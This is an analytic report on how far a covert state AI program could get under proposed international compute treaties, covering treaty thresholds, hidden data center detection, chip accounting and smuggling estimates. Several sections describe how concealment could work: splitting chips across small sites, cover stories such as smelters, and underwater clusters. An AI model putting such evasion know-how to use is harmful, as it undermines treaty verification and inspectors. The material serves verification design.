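# The cost of hiding frontier AI development: how far a covert program would lag, and whether secrecy lowers or raises the risk

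## What has to be estimated

Covert AI development is the building of advanced artificial intelligence by a government or company that hides the project's existence from other states or from inspectors. The subject comes up mainly in arms control, where several research groups have drafted agreements under which states would slow or halt work on the most capable systems. Assessing such a draft requires estimating how many projects a ban would drive into hiding instead of stopping, and how far those projects would get. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this might change once governments recognise how superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, would affect relations between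 states.

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. Even if that is right, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the transparent projects as stopping all advances from 2035 to 2040, so any progress a hidden project made in those five years would narrow its lag.

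### Chips, operations and models

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Both consist mostly of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, each counted as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The amount of work is measured in FLOP, and the speed in FLOP per second. Specialised AI chips do this work, usually thousands of them in a data center that supplies power, cooling and fast links between the chips.

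Because chips differ, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), after a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues fix the unit at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. They grant that other properties, such as fast memory, matter as well, though less than raw speed. No training run gets the full speed out of its chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume 40 percent, which gives a simple conversion:

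training FLOP = number of H100e × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × seconds of running time

Ten thousand H100e running for 100 days perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than the 2.1 × 10^25 that Berg and Ho give for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

Gan divides a company's computing power among serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. He assumes that a company going at full speed puts half into making models stronger and 5 percent into safety. A hidden program has no outside customers and can put nearly all its computing power into research, so comparing chip counts alone overstates its disadvantage by up to a factor of two.

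Chips are also only one of the two inputs. The other is algorithms, and better ones reach the same ability with fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training computation by the efficiency of the algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a fixed level of ability falls threefold each year, so a run of 10^24 FLOP today does what 9 × 10^24 did two years ago. That rate is an average, and some advances bring much larger gains. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

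Finally, a hidden program can start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and train it further.

### Hidden, as opposed to secret

Most military research is secret in that outsiders know it exists but not what it contains. A covert program, as the term is used here, hides its very existence. The two kinds of program differ greatly in resources.

Berg and Ho estimated what the United States could achieve with a national AI project funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. They assume ample money and political support but don't specify how secret the project would be. It could gather the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips and complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 500 times the largest run known in July 2025. It would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and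 the government could requisition power and give its own orders priority. The project's code and results might be classified, but its existence would be obvious.

A covert program cannot place large orders in its own name, commandeer power stations or recruit openly. It does not necessarily need a secret building, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes undeclared work inside known data centers from AI chips in hidden data centers or large scattered collections, and an inspector must rule out both. The estimates below concern hidden chips, where concealment is most burdensome.

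### The covert penalty and its baselines

The covert penalty is the capability or time an actor loses by working in secret. Strictly, the baseline is the same actor doing the same work openly, but discussions of covert programs often use two other baselines. The open frontier is the most capable AI that visible developers have built by a given date, and the permitted frontier is the most capable AI that an agreement allows at that date.

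An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Capability is measured in years of normal frontier progress, starting from zero on the day an agreement freezes development. One country stays outside the agreement and continues at the old pace. A state that signed runs a covert program, which reaches level 1 after three years.

| Baseline | Level after three years | Where the covert program stands |
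|---|---|---|
| The same state, working openly | 2.5 | 1.5 years behind |
| Open frontier (the country outside) | 3 | 2 years behind |
| Permitted frontier | 0 | 1 year ahead |

Secrecy reduced this state's progress by 60 percent, but the state still has AI that the agreement was meant to prevent. If the outside country had also signed and complied, the open frontier would have made no progress, and the covert program, though slow, would have the most capable AI in the world.

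Only a comparison with what the same actor would have achieved openly isolates how much secrecy slows a program. A state that was already two years behind before it hid anything would trail the open frontier even without secrecy, so that part of its lag is not due to hiding. Inspectors care most about the comparison with the permitted frontier, which shows whether a violation yields a new capability or a worse version of what everyone already has.

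"A year behind" is ambiguous too. Gan distinguishes the capability gap, which is the distance between two programs on some ability scale, from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. A third quantity, catch-up time, is how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead. In his worked scenario, a follower with a six-month calendar lag needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, because about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, or knowledge flowing from the leader, which dwindles as the gap closes.

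Computing power keeps growing during a pause, however, so a program that starts to cheat later gets there in less time. The 12 months shrink to 8.6 if the follower begins a year into the pause and to 5.7 if it begins after two years, even though its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. In a 36-month pause the follower overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and several are judgments borrowed from the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that the follower cheats with its whole normal program and that secrecy doesn't slow it down. A state that could use only a hidden fraction of its chips would take longer, and how much longer has to be estimated.

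### What the agreements would forbid

The permitted frontier depends on the text of the agreement. The most detailed draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict capability before training, so their draft limits computation instead.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The limit for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP, since many older models are openly available and the most a treaty can do is prevent large modifications. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over code and data for review, and use only techniques on an approved list. The commentary describes these runs as needing a report but no approval, but the article itself requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese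 inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. A state must register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, and move it to a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape registration is too slow for a forbidden run. The draft also bans research that would advance frontier methods, and it treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

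Other proposals set the threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure. Those four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below applies the conversion given earlier.

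| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100e needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 300 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | about 3,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 300,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 300,000 |

The proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes what counts as a successful covert program. When Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, some existing models had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24. A limit of 10^27 was higher than the compute used for any model known in mid-2025, and Berg and Ho estimate that the largest took around 4 × 10^26. A few hundred hidden chips are enough to violate the low limit, and Koopmanschap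 and Barten expect detection to get much harder below about 10,000 H100e. But so few chips could train only a relatively weak model. Scher and colleagues chose the low limit partly for this reason, to leave a buffer as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, however, a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 could be trained within their limit after only about one year.

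A covert program can also break the limit without passing the permitted frontier. Under the MIRI draft, people would keep using older, larger models, so a covert run of 10^24 FLOP would break the rules but produce nothing better than what is legally available. To pass the permitted frontier, the program has to beat the best of those older models. Matching a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 117,000 H100e with unchanged algorithms, and each larger model that developers finish before the agreement takes effect raises that number.

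### The running case

Suppose a state signs an agreement but secretly keeps 500,000 H100e. This number is an assumption taken to match the covert project in the AI 2040 scenario, and nobody has shown that a state could hide that many. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research and development, so the hidden stock is 0.25% of the world total. The hidden chips would cost about $16 billion at 2025 prices and draw about 500 megawatts, at roughly one kilowatt each.

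If all its chips were in one place and working normally, the program could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days of training, or about twice that in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that Berg and Ho assume. It would cross MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half and a limit of 10^25 in 14 hours, and it would reach 10^27 in 58 days. The visible national project that Berg and Ho describe has 54 times as many chips.

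These figures are a ceiling because they leave out the losses from concealment. The program's effective compute is the number of chips that still work multiplied by the share of their speed it can use, the running time and the efficiency of its algorithms. Concealment can reduce every factor except the running time, and the losses multiply. If, for illustration, the state lost half its chips, half their usable speed and half its algorithmic efficiency, it would keep an eighth of the ceiling, equivalent to a run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is far above the two lower limits and well below 10^27.

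The order of estimation follows from the product. The first estimate is of hardware, meaning how many chips a state can hide and how many it can keep running without lawful imports. Efficiency is next, since scattered sites with slow links waste part of what the chips could do. People and knowledge together determine the quality of the algorithms, which depends on the researchers a program can recruit and keep in secret and on what it can take from open research and open models. An assessor can then use these four estimates to work out time, meaning the delay against each of the three baselines.

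Safety has to be estimated separately from speed, because a slower program may also be more careless. The last estimate is net risk, which depends on the displacement share, the fraction of programs that go into hiding instead of stopping when a government threatens enforcement. This share can't be determined by counting chips. If it is small, a ban can lower total risk even if each hidden program is more dangerous than the open one it replaced.

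## How much computing power can stay hidden

An assessor can estimate the maximum size of a hidden program in two ways. The first is to look for large sites. A site full of AI chips draws a lot of power and gives off as much heat, so above some size satellites or electricity records should reveal it. The second is to count chips. Manufacturers have sold a roughly known number, and subtracting every chip whose location someone has checked leaves the most that anyone could be hiding. A state might hide 500,000 H100e from the first method by spreading them across many small sites, because that method limits only the size of each site. The second method limits the total, so those chips would still show up as unaccounted for.

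Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored places, and finding chips already hidden. For each task, they ask how small a violation can get before enforcement fails. Inspectors can watch monitored chips one by one or cut the power to a whole facility, so a lower limit makes that task more expensive but not impossible. They think control of new chips also holds up, because so few factories make them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, since a smaller site is harder to recognise and resembles more ordinary buildings. Yet the eight proposals they compare concentrate on monitored chips. If the control of new chips works, inspectors have to complete the search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

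### Power, heat and look-alikes

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100e and describe how the cooling equipment changes as a site gets smaller. The table adds the number of sites the running case would need at each size.

| Site (H100e) | Steady power | Typical cooling | Look-alikes | Sites for 500,000 H100e |
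|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | long rows of cooling towers or chillers | large data centers, cryptocurrency mines, smelters | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, some factories and large hospitals | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hotels, hospitals and cold stores | 500 |
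| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus millions of commercial buildings | 5,000 |

The data center counts originally come from Pilz and Heim (2023), who estimated how many sites exceed 10 MW and how many exceed 0.1 MW. They thought their estimate for sites above 10 MW was probably too low because they had poor data on China and on companies' private facilities.

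Sites become harder to detect most sharply between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e. The larger site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment is the same kind of long metal box that supermarkets and mid-size offices have. At 0.1 MW, the chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

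Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues AI data centers, looks for similar signs. Its *Methodology* distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts also use the cooling equipment to estimate capacity. They counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. *CoreWeave Chester VA* covers a site of 88,000 H100e and 82 MW, close to the top row of the table. Analysts judged that one building there was running because the moving fans had left coloured streaks in the image.

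Amazon's standard data center building, however, has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A site in the 10,000 H100e class may therefore lack the outdoor fans that would otherwise make it conspicuous. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

Electricity records offer a separate way to find hidden data centers, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. The utility that holds the records is usually in the suspected state, which can withhold them, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them.

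Thermal images can show whether a building is active. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Texas that shows heat from the cooling systems at a resolution of 3.5 metres. However, the mine's owner was not hiding it, and heat alone may not distinguish AI chips from bitcoin machines. Aircraft and drones can capture more detail than satellites but need access to the state's airspace. Ground sensors could pick up vibration from an underground site, but only after someone suspects the location, perhaps because of a whistleblower.

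### One satellite test and its limits

Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of about 10,000 H100e assumes that nobody tries to conceal the site. It relies heavily on a classifier by Joshua Clymer (2025) that distinguishes data centers from other buildings in satellite images. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

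That pattern fits the cooling argument, but four misses can't establish where detection stops. The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, but the largest of these was 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might work well at 5 MW. Even for sites of 3.2 MW or less, the evidence is weak, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen.

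The perfect score above 10 MW has the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites the sample held. Ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true miss rate as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A hundred out of a hundred would lower that upper limit to 3 percent.

False alarms also make hidden data centers harder to find. Suppose a classifier detects every large data center but also flags one in a thousand ordinary buildings. A search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms, and inspectors would have to check them all to find a few real sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence.

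Applying any of this to a site that someone is hiding would be the most serious error, because Clymer's result concerns data centers whose owners had no reason to disguise them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. They are very uncertain about this range, and they say intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

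Epoch AI's catalogue calls for the same caution. Koopmanschap and Barten put its coverage at 15 percent of the world's AI chips. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45 percent of deployed computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. Coverage has grown quickly, but the searches usually began with a lead. For example, after a newspaper report placed some Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts found freshly cleared land in images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A covert program would not announce itself or file an honest permit, so analysts would not know which county to search. The capacity missing from the catalogue is not really hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

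### An extreme case on the seabed

Some analysts have suggested that a state could avoid these signs by putting data centers underwater, where satellites can't see the cooling equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100e on the seafloor.

They estimate a power demand of 150 to 200 MW, because servers and network equipment roughly double the 70 MW the chips alone would use. The one-kilowatt rule behind the table is therefore too low for a site of actual H100s. At 2 MW per sealed pod, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. No independently verified underwater pod has reached 2 MW. Microsoft's pod, which ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kW and contained no GPUs, the chips used for AI training.

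Power and cooling are manageable. Existing submarine cables carry far more than 200 MW, and seawater cools better than air. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one roughly every half hour. Repairs often require a technician to unplug and reseat a network component or clean dust from an optical fibre. In a sealed pod, nobody can do this until a ship has lifted the pod. Microsoft's undersea servers failed only an eighth as often as similar ones on land, partly because dry nitrogen prevents corrosion, but nitrogen does not prevent faults in optical connections. A wealthy state could install many spare chips and links and route around failures, but Teague and colleagues expect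 that the failures would still seriously delay training.

Once running, the cluster would be hard to find by its heat. The temperature rise at the surface is roughly

waste heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

If a data centre releases 200 MW of heat into water across a width of 100 metres, and the heat mixes to a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the rise in water temperature to 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Most open coastal water moves faster than that. In almost still water the rise would be at least 0.7 °C, so a lake or sheltered inlet would be a poor hiding place. Transformers also hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, which is usually inside the state's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also make the same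 sound.

Construction of an underwater site would be easier to notice. Perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pods, and only 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Those ships normally broadcast their positions, and satellite radar can help identify a ship that stops broadcasting. After construction, repair ships would have to keep returning to the same spot. Teague and colleagues judge underwater sites a much less likely choice than mines or ordinary industrial buildings, where technicians can walk to a broken part. But workers and spare parts have to reach any hidden cluster regularly, and the harder a site is to reach, the more of its chips will be out of service.

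### What chip records leave unexplained

Koopmanschap and Barten take their chip count from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

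The "chips" in this count are almost certainly H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. One of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a missing million could be 400,000 physical chips, and the 500,000 H100e of the running case could be 200,000.

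A chip can also be untraced without being hidden. Five American technology companies own 71 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI, and their purchases are comparatively well documented. The remaining owners are harder to list. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures mentions dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects in countries such as Canada and France, and the carmaker Tesla, which alone reported 120,000 H100e. These buyers have no need to hide, but analysts lack a full breakdown of their purchases.

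Many of the chips are also not yet installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally counts a chip when the vendor delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else. Installation takes weeks or months more. If the delay is one quarter, about 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold were still in warehouses, on trucks or in unfinished buildings at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters, about 8 million were. Both figures are several times the million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained.

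Errors in the count are just as large. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the chips that Google designs for itself at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a range more than a million wide. The figure of a million missing chips is a judgment about what better records would show, and the true number of hidden chips could be close to zero.

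It could also be higher than a million, because purchase records don't show where chips are now. Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million H100e to Chinese customers as an owner category, but gives no addresses. Any state could take over chips that a domestic company had bought openly and move them to a secret site. Some recorded owners may also no longer have their chips, since smugglers brought an estimated 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025. Inspectors should subtract only the chips that somebody has physically checked. Before the first inspections under an agreement, nearly the whole stock would be unverified.

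Accounting for chips gets harder as the industry grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been increasing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The running case assumes a total of 200 million H100e. If records still left 5 percent of that unexplained, the same share as a million out of 20 million, the gap would be 10 million H100e, twenty times the 500,000 hidden. To rule out a hidden program of that size by accounting alone, inspectors would have to account for 99.75 percent of the total. Estimates from company revenue are far too imprecise for that. A register that follows each chip from the factory might be precise enough, but it would include older chips only if their owners declared them or inspectors found them.

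### One large site or fifty smaller ones

For the running case, 500 MW is reasonable only if the chips are recent. Epoch AI counts 1.47 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100, which would bring the total to about 740 MW. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, newer chips deliver 1.02 million H100e from 824 MW. At that ratio, the hidden program would need about 400 MW. Cooling and other building services add 20 to 50 percent in either case.

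If the state put all 500 MW of computing equipment in one place, the site would rank about fifth among the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI lists. It would need around seventeen cooling towers of the kind in Omaha, and its construction would be visible from space for months or years. The state could hardly keep such a site from being seen, so it would need a believable cover story, such as a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. That might satisfy an analyst with satellite images, but an inspector with the right to enter could disprove it in a day, and the state would lose the whole program.

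Fifty sites of 10 MW would each be close to the size at which Clymer's classifier last worked. Each would be easier to explain, but the state would have to succeed fifty times. If inspectors find each site with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^50

If each of fifty sites independently has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is 92 percent. At 1 percent per site, it is still 39 percent. For an even chance that all fifty stay secret, the risk per site has to be below 1.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single large site.

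Yet the fifty sites would protect the chips better. At a risk of 5 percent each, the state would expect to lose two or three sites and keep 95 percent of its computing power. Splitting the chips up makes it more likely that other states learn of the violation but less likely that they stop it at once. Which effect matters more depends on what happens after the first discovery. If the sites share a building design, a supplier or a maintenance crew, one find can lead to the others, much as the Indiana site helped analysts recognise the buildings in Mississippi. The risks are then no longer independent, so the chance that every site stays secret and the chance that inspectors find many of them together are both higher than the formula implies.

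With 500 sites of 1 MW, the cooling equipment would no longer stand out, but the acceptable risk per site would fall to 0.14 percent. More people would have to know about the program, and training across so many sites would waste some of the chips' capacity.

Assessors can also go wrong when they combine detection methods, because the methods may be much less independent when a program is concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, so if each method misses 20 percent of sites, both together would miss only 4 percent. That is plausible for ordinary data centers. But a state that put its chips inside a working factory with its own power plant could defeat both methods with the same disguise, and the combined miss rate would stay near 20 percent.

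## Getting and maintaining chips without lawful imports

A state that wants 500,000 hidden H100e can smuggle them in, set aside chips it or its companies bought lawfully before an agreement began, or make its own. It must then keep them running without a warranty or regular deliveries of parts. Smuggling has left the most public evidence, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and journalists and prosecutors have tracked the chips that still get in.

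### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. It combines an estimate of chips leaving lawful channels with an estimate of chips on sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

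The first estimate starts with indictments and news investigations, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. The analysts lower that figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never reached China, then raise it to account for undetected smuggling. Their median guess is that 25 percent of smuggling is detected, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. This guess affects the result most. If 100,000 H100e of the reported diversion is real, the total is 1 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

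The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 the analysts assume 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. With values near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors would sell 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so the analysts assume vendors handle about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the 2024 total to roughly 146,000 chips. Over both years, the full model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

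The nearly 300,000 H100e in public cases is not a proven minimum, because two cases account for nine tenths of it and neither is fully established. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of that to China, although other passages suggest that at least half arrived. The second case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia later counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling happens but that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted the chips, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

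If half the Supermicro servers reached China and none of the Megaspeed chips did, the public cases would add up to only about 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI therefore treats the 300,000 as neither a minimum nor a maximum. Its analysts still think the true total is almost certainly higher, because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

The interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is also narrower than the evidence justifies. The analysts averaged random draws from the two models, so a high draw from one often offset a low draw from the other, and extreme averages became rare. But both models estimate the same quantity, and if one is wrong, averaging it with the other does not make the answer more certain. An assessor who can't tell which model to trust should use the full range of 180,000 to 2.3 million.

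Other published estimates offer little independent support. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's vendor model also borrows from Grunewald and Fist, so all three estimates share some assumptions.

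Very little of this trade appears in open records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, in trade data from 2023 to 2025. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each, and at that price the shipments held perhaps 450 more. Together, these are about a thousandth of the chips in the running case. C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the trade.

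### What a smuggled chip costs

Chips resold in China can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. The prices in three brokered deals it lists come to between $48,000 and $52,000 per H100-class chip, apparently including the servers. In the two deals where the manufacturer's price is known, the markups were about 30 and 100 percent.

Grunewald and Fist instead concluded from the 2024 reports that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. The disagreement may come from which legal price is used for comparison, since many American buyers pay more than the manufacturer's price.

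At 1.5 to 2 times the lawful price, the chips in the running case would cost $24 billion to $32 billion instead of $16 billion. A large state could afford the difference. But these prices come from a market in which brokers can still find plenty of chips. If an agreement made smuggled chips scarce, a state might not be able to buy 500,000 at any price.

### Why a treaty would change the numbers

Today's smugglers mainly face the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Its export enforcement budget was $55 million in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that chip smugglers could spend more than fifteen times what BIS spends on policing AI chips. A single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit BIS investigations inside China, where selling a restricted chip is legal.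 A smuggled chip is therefore fairly safe once it enters the country. Existing estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China don't cover how many could stay hidden from inspectors afterwards.

The enormous lawful trade in chips also helps smugglers. Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, whose products may pass through several distributors before they reach a user, so a few thousand missing chips don't stand out. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends that exporters give extra scrutiny to data centers of 10 MW or more. Data centers below about that size are also hard to detect by satellite, so both checks are weaker for smaller sites.

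The rules have also had gaps. In May 2025 the US government cancelled a licensing rule without making clear whether American firms still needed a licence to sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A year later it said they did, but let buyers keep running the chips they already had, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026).

Past smuggling is a poor guide to smuggling under a treaty, because several governments could enforce the same rules, inspectors could enter buildings, and factories could register every new chip. Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e. At that rate, a state that received all of it would need about a year to collect the 500,000 H100e in the running case. If a treaty stopped nine tenths of the smuggling, it would need more than ten years.

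The figures could also be too low. The known smugglers are mostly brokers working for profit, whereas a government could use its intelligence services and might value the chips far more than any company does. Smuggling figures hardly matter for a state with a large lawful stock of chips at home, such as the United States.

### Tracking where chips are

As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring location tracking for AI chips. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. The version introduced in May 2025 would have required location checks on exported chips within 180 days, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee passed a weaker version in March 2026. This version gives the Commerce Department a year and allows periodic on-site audits in place of location checks, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security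 Act* (2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text does not require surprise audits, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive.

Lawmakers were trying to attach this and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. The Senate also passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, but it still needed House approval, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

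Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking a chip's identity and location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is on the order of 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the tool is a program on the customer's servers, with no built-in GPS and no remote off switch. Someone who steals a server can presumably remove the program, although the server would then stop reporting, which would be a warning.

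The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a check that is harder to fake. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a signal within 10 milliseconds, it is less than 1,500 kilometres from the sender, or less than about 1,000 if the signal travels through optical fibre. The Institute for Progress considers this method precise enough to identify the country the chip is in and says it needs no new hardware.

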